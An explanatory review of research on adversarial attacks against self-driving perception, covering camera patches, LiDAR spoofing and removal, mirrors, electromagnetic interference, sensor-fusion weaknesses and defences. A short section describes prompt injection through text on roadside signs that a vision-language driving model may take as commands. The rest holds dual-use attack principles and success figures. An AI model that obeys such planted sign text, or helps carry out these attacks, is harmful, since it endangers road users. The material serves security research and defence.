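Lane-keeping systems are also vulnerable because they have to follow worn and dirty lines, so they can't require markings to have a standard shape. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an attack that imitates dirt on the road surface and shifts the detected lane to the left, so the car steers left. In the original demonstration, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), the car could leave its lane before a driver would have had time to react. A survey, *Physical Adversarial Attack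 meets Computer Vision* (2022), reports experiments on a production system, Tesla's Autopilot, in which markings on the road led it to follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic. Later software updates may have changed such results.

Posters laid on the road can also make a camera-based 3D detector report an object that isn't there. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* compares vivid posters with ones that look like the road surface. The road-like posters are harder for people to notice but need accurate colours, so lighting, reflections and small printing errors can spoil them. Wrinkling or partly covering a poster usually moved the false object but didn't remove it. The researchers didn't test either kind in rain or at night, but they expect both to work poorly because the camera would miss much of the pattern.

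Attackers can also use light instead of print. The 2022 survey describes short-lived perturbations that an attacker projects onto a sign and can switch off, leaving nothing behind. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists phantom lanes projected from drones or shown on digital billboards, as well as shadows made by blocking sunlight. Bright sun should weaken projections, because a projector can only add light, but shadow attacks need sun. Research has also moved to light that people can't see, as in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025).

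### Text that a driving model reads

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and answers in text. Because such a model can read, it has a weakness that a sign detector doesn't have. An attacker can write an instruction on a roadside board, and the model may treat it as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) built such an attack for robots and vehicles. It automatically searches for wording that changes the model's decision, then places the text in the scene as a sign. They tested it on drones making emergency landings or tracking objects from the air, on a driving agent and on a real robotic vehicle, but not on a production car. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier attacks.

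Text avoids some of the problems that defeated the early stop-sign patterns, because a word keeps its meaning at any distance where the camera can read it and small colour errors don't matter. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that matches the text's font, style and position to its surroundings and still works after the text is printed and photographed. But it also finds that existing methods often depend on a particular task, question or model and lack robustness under varied physical conditions. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of smart glasses, notes that little work has examined text attacks in the physical world.

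Defences against odd pixel patterns are unlikely to help here, because the attack can consist of legible words. The model also can't ignore all text, since the car has to obey a real "road closed" sign. It has to determine who put the sign there and whether it applies to the car.

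## How can LiDAR be fooled, and on which sensors has it been shown?

A LiDAR records when its light comes back, not what a surface looks like, so it can't read a sign. To hide a lorry from it or make one appear, an attacker has to change the light the sensor receives. He can send false signals into the sensor or place something in the scene whose shape or reflectivity misleads it. Researchers also edit stored point clouds, which tests the detector without involving a sensor.

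### How a false echo moves a point

After firing a pulse, a LiDAR waits for the echo. If a stronger pulse from elsewhere arrives in that time, the sensor treats it as the echo and computes a distance from it. The echo from a lorry 30 m away takes 200 nanoseconds. If a false pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the sensor reports a point at 15 m in the same direction. An attacker can therefore move a point along the beam but not sideways.

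The false pulse has added a point at 15 m and removed one from the lorry. An injection attack arranges many such points into the shape of an object. A removal attack only has to move the points off the real object, either by scattering them or by placing them so close to the sensor that it discards them as unreliable.

Drawing a fake shape takes precise timing. The attacker has to observe the sensor's pulses, know its scanning pattern and predict when it will fire next. Researchers call this synchronised spoofing. In an unsynchronised attack, the attacker doesn't predict the timing, but sends pulses so often that one arrives almost every time the sensor is waiting for an echo. The resulting points appear at random distances, so they can't form the shape of a car, though they can be enough to erase a real car from the sensor's data.

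The earliest LiDAR spoofing attack, from 2015, sent the sensor's own pulses back to it and so didn't need to predict them. A returned pulse can't arrive sooner than an ordinary echo from the attacker's position, so the false object never appeared closer than the attacker. Synchronised attacks, introduced in 2017, removed this limit.

### One old sensor and six others

For years, nearly all this research used a single LiDAR, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Papers on injection assumed that an attacker could place about 200 points in any chosen shape, but none had measured whether this was possible. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato and colleagues tested nine LiDARs, three first-generation and six newer. They also used five detectors of three types, and ran one of them, PointPillars, in versions trained on five datasets.

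The assumption was too modest for the VLP-16. The team injected more than 6,000 points across 80 degrees and drew recognisable cars, people and letters. Individual points were off by about 10 cm within a scan, and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 cm between scans. A car close ahead produces around 2,000 points across 15 degrees. Earlier attacks used fewer than 200 points, so they depended on detectors that accept a very incomplete car. With 6,000 points, an attacker can draw a complete car, so software defences that look for incomplete ones may fail.

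None of the other six sensors in the injection measurements let an attacker inject a chosen shape. The VLP-32c, also first-generation, fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. Four of the newer sensors vary the time between pulses at random, so an attacker cannot predict the next pulse. The fifth, the XT32, appears to use a pulse fingerprint. It sends two pulses for each measurement and accepts an echo only if the gap between its pulses matches. Manufacturers added both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, not for security.

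The table shows how many points the team added and removed on real, stationary sensors. Injection was synchronised on the two older sensors and random on the others. Removal was unsynchronised on every sensor.

| Sensor | Relevant feature | Points injected | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Helios | random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
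| Horizon | random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| L515 | random timing | 321 | about 206,000 |
| OS1-32 | random timing | 28 | 28 |
| XT32 | fingerprint | 113 | 113 |

The OS1-32 works at an unusual wavelength, and the team had no laser that matched it, so its low figures don't show that it is secure. The L515 has a range of only 9 m, so most of the displaced points probably fell outside it and vanished. That would explain why the attack removed so many more points than it added.

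### Would a detector believe the false car?

Sato and colleagues answered this in simulation. They placed a false car 0 to 14 m ahead in a scene from KITTI and shifted each of its points as a real attack would:

$$x' = x + \left(\delta_{\text{rand}} + \delta_{\text{inner}} + \delta_{\text{inter}}\right)\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Here *x* is the position the attacker intends, measured from the sensor, and *x*/‖*x*‖ is the direction of the beam. The error δ_inner is the 10 cm found on the VLP-16, and δ_inter is the 35 cm found on the same sensor. The third error, δ_rand, comes from the sensor's random timing. Its standard deviation ranges from 1.5 m for the Helios to 110 m for the Pixell, another of the nine LiDARs.

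Without random timing, the false car fooled the five KITTI-trained detectors in 80% to 100% of cases. With random timing, the average success rate over five sensors' timing patterns was between 16% and 34%, depending on the detector. Training data mattered more than the type of detector. For PointPillars, the average was 10% in the version from Apollo, Baidu's open driving software, 16% when trained on the Waymo dataset, 90% when trained on Lyft and 100% when trained on nuScenes.

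The last two figures may exaggerate the danger, because an attack counted as successful if any detected box overlapped the intended car. A detector that outputs many boxes for scattered points will often meet that condition. The results only partly support the paper's advice to make the timing as random as possible. Attacks on the KITTI version of PointPillars succeeded 2% of the time with the Helios's small timing variations and 60% of the time with the Pixell's much larger ones.

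Fingerprinting reduced the success of injection by only 3% on average when it was modelled by keeping just 100 randomly chosen points of the false car, about as many as got through on the XT32. Distant real cars return equally few points, so a detector that ignored such small clusters would miss them. The versions of PointPillars trained on Lyft and nuScenes data detected a car from as few as 10 points.

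### Removal on newer sensors

Fingerprinting protects better than random timing against removal, the reverse of the result for injection. Synchronised removal failed on every newer sensor, but the unsynchronised attack needs no prediction and still worked on most of those with random timing. In a physical test, it hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for over 10 seconds. In simulated tests on detectors, the Helios's random timing lowered the attack's success by 35% on average compared with the VLP-16, and the XT32's fingerprint lowered it by 63%. A hundred false points are enough to suggest a car, but an attacker must remove far more than that to hide a car that has thousands.

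The team then used Apollo to simulate whole drives in which the car approached a stationary saloon at 40 km/h. When the attack began 18 m or more from the saloon, the car hit it in all ten trials with a VLP-16, a VLP-32c or a Helios. When the attack began at 10 m, there was one collision in 30 trials. Braking from 40 km/h at 5 m/s² takes about 12 m, so the car had probably begun to brake by then. There were no collisions at any distance with the XT32, which suggests that a fingerprint protects well against removal even though it fails against injection. Random timing, by contrast, stopped most false cars but didn't prevent the simulated crashes.

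The detectors showed a similar trade-off. Real cars were hardest to hide from the Lyft and nuScenes versions of PointPillars, which accepted nearly every false car. The Waymo and Apollo versions rejected most false cars, but real cars were easier to hide from them. Tuning a detector against one attack may therefore make it more vulnerable to the other.

Making the fingerprint more complex costs range. Eye safety limits the total light per measurement, so if a sensor splits it into *N* pulses, each has 1/*N* of the power, and the range falls roughly as

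$$r_N \approx \frac{r_1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Using four pulses would cut a 200 m sensor's range to about 100 m. Random timing does not reduce the range, and Sato and colleagues recommend it for all future LiDARs.

All the physical tests in this study used stationary sensors, most within 10 metres of the attacker, and none involved a production vehicle. The study excluded LiDARs that work at 1,550 nanometres and the proprietary LiDARs in Waymo's robotaxis.

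### Attacks on moving cars

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on a LiDAR moving at 10 to 60 km/h. Other research groups attacked LiDARs on moving targets at no more than 5 km/h. In the 2025 tests, a person drove a car with the LiDAR on its roof along a closed private road. The team attacked from the roadside, starting when the car was about 110 m away, to try to hide a pedestrian standing 2 m beside the lane. They made four runs at each speed.

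They also had a new attack for fingerprinting sensors. It estimates roughly when the sensor will scan the target and concentrates its pulses on that moment, so that many more of them match the expected gap by chance. In stationary tests, it removed 96% of the points from the central field of the XT32 and all of the points from the central field of another fingerprinting sensor, the AT128. The older attack removed at most about 20% from either. The XT32 had prevented every simulated collision a year earlier, but the new attack hid a real car from it outdoors in 98% of cases over 15 seconds. On a third fingerprinting sensor, the Livox Mid-360, even the older attack worked.

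The table shows the results at 60 km/h for the Horizon, which has random timing, and the AT128. "Seen" is how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack, across all speeds. "Hidden" is the attack's reported success rate.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: seen | Horizon: hidden | AT128: seen | AT128: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
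| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |

The Horizon results are strong evidence. Between 20 and 40 m, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and almost never with it, and higher speeds didn't weaken the effect. The team gives the braking distance from 60 km/h as 20 m, while at a deceleration of 5 m/s² it is 28 m. A car that first detected a pedestrian in its lane after the attack faded would therefore be too late to stop.

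For the AT128, the results are convincing only beyond 40 m. At 20 to 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time without any attack, so a 50% success rate doesn't show that the attack had any effect. Closer than 10 m, the detector did better under attack than without it. The researchers attribute the attack's decline at short range mainly to scans where their equipment failed to detect the sensor's light, and they expect that an attacker could fix this.

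The injection result is harder to judge because the team counted injected points but didn't report whether a detector identified them as an object. They projected a false wall at a VLP-32c on a car moving at 60 km/h and placed about 1,000 points on average when the car was 20 to 30 m from the wall. Faking a flat wall takes less control over individual points than faking a car, so this test doesn't contradict the finding that the VLP-32c prevents attackers from injecting precise shapes.

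Sato and colleagues tested whether a car would react, using a small development vehicle with a VLP-32c and Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, it stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock-up of an SUV. With the removal attack, it drove into the mock-up at up to 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted. Autoware found objects by clustering points, without a neural network, so the attack did not depend on a weakness of deep learning.

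The high-speed tests therefore had a human driver, the self-driving tests were slow, and neither used a production vehicle. The road was straight and flat, and the attackers knew the height of the LiDAR. The researchers informed companies developing LiDAR-based driving systems before publishing. Robotaxi operators may also have their own countermeasures.

Both removal attacks leave a cloud of randomly scattered points, which rarely occurs in normal driving. Sato and colleagues suggest that a car should detect this pattern and slow down. The car still wouldn't detect the missing pedestrian, but it would detect that something was wrong. Comparing successive scans could also help.

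### Misleading the car about its own position

Many self-driving systems also use LiDAR to work out where they are. In a process called scan matching, the software compares each new scan with earlier ones or with a map, and looks for the car movement that best lines up the points. False points can shift the estimated position away from the true one, even if no detector mistakes them for an object. An error of 0.29 m can be enough to leave the lane on an ordinary road, according to an earlier analysis cited in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026).

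Previous attacks of this kind worked mainly in open places, because in a street full of walls and corners the many correct points outweigh the false ones. Nagata and colleagues strengthened the attack by shaping the false points so that the errors all push the estimate in the same direction, and by moving the points from scan to scan so that the errors accumulate. Scan matching rejects pairs of points that lie too far apart, so the attack works best when the false points move almost as far as this limit allows.

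In simulation, Nagata and colleagues tried 100 attack positions along each of three routes on a university campus, with three localisation programs. A false wall at a fixed distance caused an error of at least 3 m in 22.8% of cases, and the new method did so in 87.2%. The physical test took place indoors, with a VLP-16 on a rig resembling a small robot. Its success rate was close to 100%, but this came from running the computation 100 times on recorded data with different random settings, not from 100 separate attacks. The team did not test the method on a road vehicle. The method also needs control over the shape of the false points, which has been shown only on the VLP-16, and the team accepts that it may have limited effect on newer sensors.

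Their defence uses sensors that a laser can't reach. Inertial sensors and wheel rotation also show how the car is moving. The defence compares this motion with the LiDAR estimate and computes

$$D = w_{\text{ori}}E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}}E_{\text{speed}}$$

where the two *E* terms measure disagreement in direction and speed, and the weights *w* set how much each counts. If *D* exceeds a threshold, the car ignores the LiDAR estimate, navigates by its inertial sensors and restarts scan matching when the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the defence caught 97% of the errors caused by spoofing. Choosing good weights for an unknown route remains difficult. Inertial estimates also drift, so the method can bridge a short attack but can't replace LiDAR for a whole journey.

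### Interference, mirrors and shaped objects

Attackers can also use electromagnetic interference instead of light, which acts on the circuits inside the sensor. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) tested this on five commercially available LiDARs and was able to add points, remove points and even switch a sensor off. The experiments were partly simulated and partly physical, and they targeted sensors rather than a production driving system. Random timing and fingerprints can't help a LiDAR that has been switched off, so defending against this attack requires shielding and software that detects the failure.

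A mirror needs no signal at all. It can deflect the LiDAR's pulses away from an object behind it, so that no echo returns. It can also send a pulse on to some other surface, from which the light returns by the same route. The sensor assumes that the light travelled in a straight line, and reports the distance

$$d = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

where *d*_LM is the distance from LiDAR to mirror and *d*_MS the distance from mirror to surface. If the mirror is 5 m away and reflects a wall 7 m further on, the wall appears 12 m away, straight through the mirror. The returning pulse is the sensor's own, with the right timing and the right fingerprint, so the features that reject false pulses will accept it.

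Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both effects in a car park with an Ouster OS1-128, a newer LiDAR. With the car standing still, a mirror in front of a traffic cone erased the cone from the point cloud at all four angles tried. Autoware then marked the spot as free to drive through, although both the cone and the mirror were there.

The size of the mirror mattered most for false objects. With two mirror tiles, Autoware's neural detector reported an unknown object. With four tiles it reported a car with 65% confidence, and with six tiles 74%. The test vehicle was a Kia Soul that the researchers had fitted with their own LiDAR and Autoware, so they didn't test a production driving system. The car drove itself at 8 km/h and stopped whenever the false object appeared. At some mirror angles the object appeared well before the turn, but at others it appeared only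 a few metres ahead and the car braked abruptly.

The collisions in the study happened only in the CARLA simulator, where a car braked from 25 km/h for a false object and the car behind ran into it. A simple program controlled the second car, so the result depends heavily on how far behind it drove and how fast it reacted. The physical finding that a driving system will stop for a reflection is more reliable.

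Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera as a defence. It showed the mirror as a cool patch against warm asphalt, and nothing where the LiDAR reported a car. They note that the contrast can disappear in hot weather. A real obstacle that a car must not ignore, such as a traffic cone or a lorry parked all night, may also be as cold as its surroundings.

Some objects mislead LiDAR by their shape or material. Researchers have 3D-printed objects designed to confuse a particular detector, laid out aluminium mats that make points disappear from the scan, and put up reflective signs and cardboard cut-outs. Yahia and colleagues compare seven earlier studies of such passive objects. Most included some physical test, but none ran a complete driving system on a real vehicle. A shape designed to fool one detector may not fool another, whereas a mirror changes the measurement before any detector receives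 it. Some researchers have built objects that fool camera and LiDAR together.

### Editing the stored point cloud

Attacks on stored data show how a detector behaves when an attacker can change the points directly. Chandorkar and colleagues compared two older and two recent LiDAR detectors on nuScenes and Waymo data, and found the recent ones as vulnerable as the older ones. On unaltered nuScenes scans, the older PointPillars and CenterPoint have an mAP of 35.9 and 58.0, and the newer PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D reach 66.9 and 70.5. The team used one black-box attack and four white-box attacks. One white-box attack adds points, one deletes points, one shifts existing points, and one targets the network's internal features.

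The attacks differed greatly in strength. On nuScenes, shifting points reduced CenterPoint's average precision for cars by 65.5%, deleting points by 15.1% and adding points by 3.9%. The black-box attack had no measurable effect. Adding points reduced average precision more for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, by 21.9%. Detectors that divide space into small 3D cells, as CenterPoint does, were more sensitive to shifted points than those that use vertical columns.

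Chandorkar and colleagues scored attacks more strictly than in the moving-vehicle tests. They excluded every object that a detector had already missed on the unaltered scan, so the detector's own failures didn't count as successful attacks. The AT128 results would need the same correction. However, they counted an attack as successful if the detector still gave the right class but with a confidence below 0.15.

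This study tested no sensor or vehicle, and its most damaging attack is hard to carry out on a road. A spoofer can move points only along the beam, and even on the VLP-16 there is an error of about 10 cm within each scan. The unsynchronised attacks that worked on newer sensors cannot control individual points. They succeed by destroying so much of the data that the detector can no longer recognise objects. Training a detector to resist small, precise shifts would help little against these attacks, so results on stored point clouds are a poor guide to which car is safer from a roadside laser.

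## Does combining camera, LiDAR and radar make perception robust?

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene, which should let a car cope when one of them fails. For example, a roadside laser that erases a pedestrian from a LiDAR's point cloud doesn't affect the radar, and a sticker that misleads a camera-based detector doesn't change the distances a LiDAR measures. This robustness depends on how the software combines the data and on whether the sensors fail separately.

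### One pedestrian, three designs

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes early, middle and late fusion by the stage at which the data are combined. For example, a car might combine a camera image of a pedestrian 25 m ahead with 40 LiDAR points from her.

In early fusion, the software combines raw data or simple features. For example, it can project each LiDAR point into the image and give it the colour of the pixel where it lands. A single network then receives 40 coloured points and outputs a box.

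In middle fusion, one network turns the image into features, which are numbers that describe what is in each region, and another does the same for the point cloud. BEVFusion places both sets of features on a map seen from above. The cell where the pedestrian stands might contain camera features typical of clothing and LiDAR features typical of a narrow upright shape. Further layers turn the combined features into one box around the pedestrian. Most recent camera-radar models use middle fusion, according to Zhou and colleagues.

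In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector. The camera detector might report a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.9 and the LiDAR detector one with 0.7. A set of rules or another network then matches the two detections and produces the final result. The open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware.AI use rules, which engineers can inspect and debug more easily than a network. But late fusion can lose weak evidence, because if both detectors' confidence falls just below a threshold, both discard the pedestrian before fusion. Middle fusion can combine such evidence, but it also mixes in misleading camera features before either sensor has produced a box that an engineer could check.

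### The redundancy argument

The argument for combining sensors as a defence is that if an attacker fools one, the software can still rely on another. This assumes that at least one sensor still gives the right answer, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) state in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. If sensors failed independently, they would rarely all be wrong together.

Suppose each of two sensors misses 1 object in 1,000, and the car reacts if either detects one. Let *p* be the chance that one sensor misses an object, and β the share of its misses whose cause also affects the other sensor. The chance that both miss it is

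$$P_{\text{both}} = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With β = 0, the chance that both sensors fail together is one in a million. With β = 0.05, it is about 1 in 20,000, or 50 times as high. Almost all of that chance comes from shared causes, so a third sensor that fails for the same reasons would hardly help. Fog is one such cause, since it degrades both camera and LiDAR. An attacker can also search for a shared cause.

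The calculation also assumes that one detection is enough to make the car react. If each sensor reports a non-existent object in 1 frame out of 1,000, the car reacts to a false detection in about 2 frames out of 1,000. If both sensors must detect an object, independent false detections fall to one in a million, but the car misses about 2 real objects in 1,000. Under either rule, an attacker can succeed by fooling only one sensor, either making a false object appear when one detection is enough or hiding a real one when both are necessary. A majority vote among three sensors can prevent this, provided that each of them can detect the object.

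### One object that misleads both sensors

Cao and colleagues found that changing an object's shape can make camera and LiDAR detection fail together, because shape affects both the image and the LiDAR points. Their method renders an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, as an image and a point cloud. It computes how moving each point on the object's surface would change both detectors' outputs, then adjusts the shape until neither detects the object. No point moved by more than 2 cm along any axis, so the cone looked slightly worn.

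The team tested a cone, a bench and a child's toy car on four pairings of camera and LiDAR detectors from Apollo and Autoware.AI. They inserted each object into 100 KITTI scenes, 7 m ahead of the car, and counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object. The success rate was 91% to 100%. Random changes to the cone's shape, similar in size to the optimised ones, succeeded only 8% of the time, so the attacks worked because of the optimisation rather than the rough surface.

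In a simulator, Apollo drove at 30 km/h towards the altered cone and hit it in all 100 runs. It stopped for the ordinary cone every time. The logs show that both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, so no rule for combining their outputs could have prevented the collision.

The physical evidence is more limited. A LiDAR on a real car detected an ordinary 75 cm cube in 84 of 99 frames and a specially shaped one in 1 of 108, but this test had no camera. The test with both sensors used a miniature road and a cone less than one-sixth of its real size. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions and the ordinary cone at 1 of 20. At full scale, those positions would be 3 to 3.5 m from the car, too close for it to stop even at low speed.

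The attack was white-box, and the team tested only rule-based late fusion. Objects made for one pairing of detectors still fooled another about 75% of the time, so an attacker may not need exact knowledge of the target. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs in other positions. This should make it harder to find a shape that fools the system, but they note that shape affects radar echoes too.

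### Attacking only the camera

An attacker may not need to fool both sensors to defeat a detector with middle fusion. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated an object on the roof of a car, optimised to make a detector miss the car. They used the same object for every car in a dataset and rendered it into both the image and the point cloud. To find out which sensor mattered, they optimised some versions of the object against only one of the detector's two input branches.

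On XENITH, a dataset of 77,818 vehicle samples from North American cities, an object with a random shape and texture hid 5.1% of the cars that the detector had found without it. An object optimised against the LiDAR branch hid 9.5%, and one optimised against the camera branch hid 42.8%. Optimising against both branches raised this only to 43.2%, so nearly all the effect came through the camera.

Tu and colleagues conclude that adding images makes a detector more vulnerable than LiDAR alone. Results on XENITH support this, since an earlier attack hid only 23.8% of cars from a LiDAR-only detector. On KITTI, the two detectors are almost equally vulnerable, with 32.8% of cars hidden from the fused detector and 31.9% from the LiDAR-only one. Even there, the camera gave no protection, although it made attacks aimed only at the LiDAR much weaker.

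The rooftop object also made the detector report nonexistent cars far away from it. Two things 40 m apart on the road can be next to each other in the image, so if the software matches a distant LiDAR point to a pixel slightly off the correct one, it gives that point the object's camera features. Adversarial training combined with a method that smooths image features cut the share of hidden cars from 43.2% to 3.6%, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. It reduced the rate of false cars only from 11.8% to 7.5%, probably because the wrong matches remained.

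Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six fused detectors with printed patterns in the camera images and left the LiDAR data unchanged. One kind of pattern lay on the road and was meant to hide everything nearby, and the other was attached to a single object. The table gives mAP for the road pattern and the target's average confidence score for the object pattern, without and with the attack.

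| Detector | mAP, pattern on the road | Target's score, pattern on the object |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Peking University) | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
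| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The road pattern worked only on the two BEVFusion models, which merge features on a map seen from above. It cut the Peking University model's average precision for pedestrians from 0.990 to 0.242. It hardly affected the other four fused detectors, which combine the sensors differently. One of these, DeepInteraction, had been the least robust of five fused detectors in the corruption test by Beemelmanns and colleagues, so a design that withstands one kind of disturbance can evidently be fragile to another.

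The object pattern lowered the target's score by 69% to 89% on all six, compared with 90% on the camera-only detector, so accurate LiDAR points on the target gave little protection. A lower score causes a missed object only if it falls below the detector's threshold.

Cheng and colleagues computed the patterns using the detectors' gradients. They optimized each road pattern for one place where the car was standing still, such as a junction. In their physical test, they photographed real pedestrians and a printed pattern, then replaced the front-camera images in 30 nuScenes frames with these photographs. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The LiDAR points still came from the original recordings, so no complete set of sensors recorded the attack.

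### False LiDAR points that match the camera image

Fusion protects against crude LiDAR spoofing. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues placed false cars in KITTI point clouds without regard to the camera image. These attacks generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of four fusion detectors. The fourth, EPNet, was vulnerable, but almost 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

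The team then exploited the fact that a single camera doesn't measure distance. It maps a point *X* metres to the side, *Y* metres up and *Z* metres ahead to the image position

$$(u, v) = \left(\frac{fX}{Z},\; \frac{fY}{Z}\right)$$

where *f* depends on the lens. Multiplying *X*, *Y* and *Z* by the same number leaves the image position unchanged. A car 1.8 m wide at 25 m therefore looks as wide as one 2.3 m wide at 32 m. If an attacker places false LiDAR points along the line of sight to a real car, in front of it or behind it, the image appears to confirm them.

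Some fused detectors first find a car in the camera image and then search the LiDAR points in that direction for one matching object. An attack that adds a false car can therefore also hide the real one, because the detector can match the false car instead. In one example, the real car was 25 m away and returned 238 LiDAR points, but 20 false points 7 m behind it were enough to make a fused detector report the car at the wrong distance.

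Hallyburton and colleagues simulated over 75 million attacks on seven detectors, four of which combine data from more than one sensor. Each attack added 2 to 200 false points at a distance between 10 m in front of a real car and 30 m behind it. Nearly all real cars 15 to 40 m away were "attackable" on every detector, meaning that at least one of the tested combinations of point count and distance produced a false car. An attacker would not necessarily succeed that often, because they would have to choose a working combination without access to the detector.

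A physical test confirmed that a spoofer behind a real car can place points at a chosen distance, but the spoofer and the LiDAR, an old VLP-16, were both stationary. In the simulations, the depth of randomly placed false points varied by only about 10 cm, whereas random timing on newer sensors displaces them much farther. The fused detectors do have this weakness, but these results don't show that an attacker could exploit it through a newer LiDAR.

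### Camera and radar

Radar seems to pair better with a camera in bad weather. Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models on nuScenes, two for object detection (RADIANT and CRN) and three for depth estimation, and disturbed one sensor at a time. They blurred the camera images in various ways or added lens distortion. For radar, they added errors to the measured distances, inserted false points or deleted real ones.

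Strong vertical blur cut CRN's mAP from 0.473 to 0.354, a loss of 25%. A 200% error in the radar distances cut it from 0.575 to 0.530, a loss of 8%. The clean scores differ, which suggests the two tests used different versions of the model or different data, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The depth model Cam&mmWave had the same clean score in both tests, so its results are easier to compare. The same blur made its average depth error about five times as large, while the 200% radar error increased it by 13% and deleting 70% of the radar points increased it by 3%.

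These disturbances were simulated and were not optimised to fool a particular model or hide a particular object. There is also no common scale for comparing the severity of a strong blur with that of a 200% distance error. The results show which sensor the models depend on, but not how well they would withstand a skilled radar attack.

The camera results may understate the models' dependence on cameras, because Zhou and colleagues altered only the images from the front camera. Under five kinds of strong blur, CRN's score levelled off at about 0.353 and RADIANT's at about 0.271. A likely explanation is that the models detected almost nothing in the blurred front view and the remaining score came from the other five cameras. If so, the radar couldn't make up for the loss of one camera.

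### Why learned fusion leans on one sensor

Networks are trained on recordings in which all sensors usually work, and the usual detection loss doesn't penalise relying on one of them. Camera images are dense and show what an object is, whereas nuScenes radar returns are sparse, so a camera-radar network can lower its loss fastest by relying on the camera. Zhou and colleagues add that many designs reinforce this reliance by first proposing objects from the image, then keeping only the radar points that match a proposal and giving doubtful points little weight. False radar points are therefore fairly harmless, but radar can't easily contribute a pedestrian whom the camera network has missed.

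A toy model shows the consequences. Suppose a network computes a pedestrian's score as

$$s = w_c\,c + w_r\,r$$

where *c* and *r* are the camera and radar evidence, both normally 1, and it reports her if *s* is above 0.5. With weights of 0.8 for the camera and 0.2 for radar, losing the radar leaves a score of 0.8 and she is still detected. Losing the camera leaves 0.2 and she disappears.

With LiDAR in place of radar, the weights might be reversed, since camera-LiDAR detectors rely on LiDAR for distance. Losing the camera image then leaves a score of 0.8, which fits the finding by Beemelmanns and colleagues that missing camera frames do little harm. But an attacker can also make the camera data misleading. If a printed pattern pushes *c* to −2, the score is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 = 0.4, and the network misses the pedestrian even though the LiDAR data are perfect. Real networks are far more complicated,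 but this is one way a sensor can matter little for ordinary accuracy and still give an attacker control. Training with a randomly withheld sensor is therefore not a complete defence, because it prepares a network for missing data but not for misleading data.

### When the sensors disagree

A cross-sensor consistency check compares the sensors' results and raises an alarm if they conflict. Zhou and colleagues propose measuring the disagreement about an object's distance as

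$$e = \frac{|d_c - d_r|}{\sigma_c + \sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where *d* is the distance from each sensor, σ its uncertainty, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the camera estimate is 30 m with an uncertainty of 3 m, and the radar measures 31 m with an uncertainty of 0.5 m, *e* is about 0.3. If a distorted image moves the camera estimate to 45 m, *e* rises to 4.

Such a check can't detect an error that both sensors share. Neither sensor detects the altered cone, so the check has nothing to compare. False points behind a real car are placed so that they agree with the image. Hallyburton and colleagues didn't test the camera-LiDAR check LIFE against this attack, but they argue that it would fail. LIFE's developers also report that it can't detect false points close behind real objects.

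The team tested three defences that look for physical inconsistencies in the LiDAR data. CARLO, which rejects an object if too many laser pulses seem to pass through it, missed at least 92% of the successful attacks. SVF, which adds a front-view confidence score to each point, missed 90%. ShadowCatcher looks for the empty region that a solid object should leave behind it. With the fused detectors, it missed 58% to 91% of the attacks and rejected 64% to 97% of the real objects.

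An attacker can also exploit a check to make it reject a real object. CARLO rejected a real car when Hallyburton and colleagues added random points behind it, because the points made it appear that pulses were passing through the car. With at most 200 false points, this worked more than 40% of the time on objects 50 m away.

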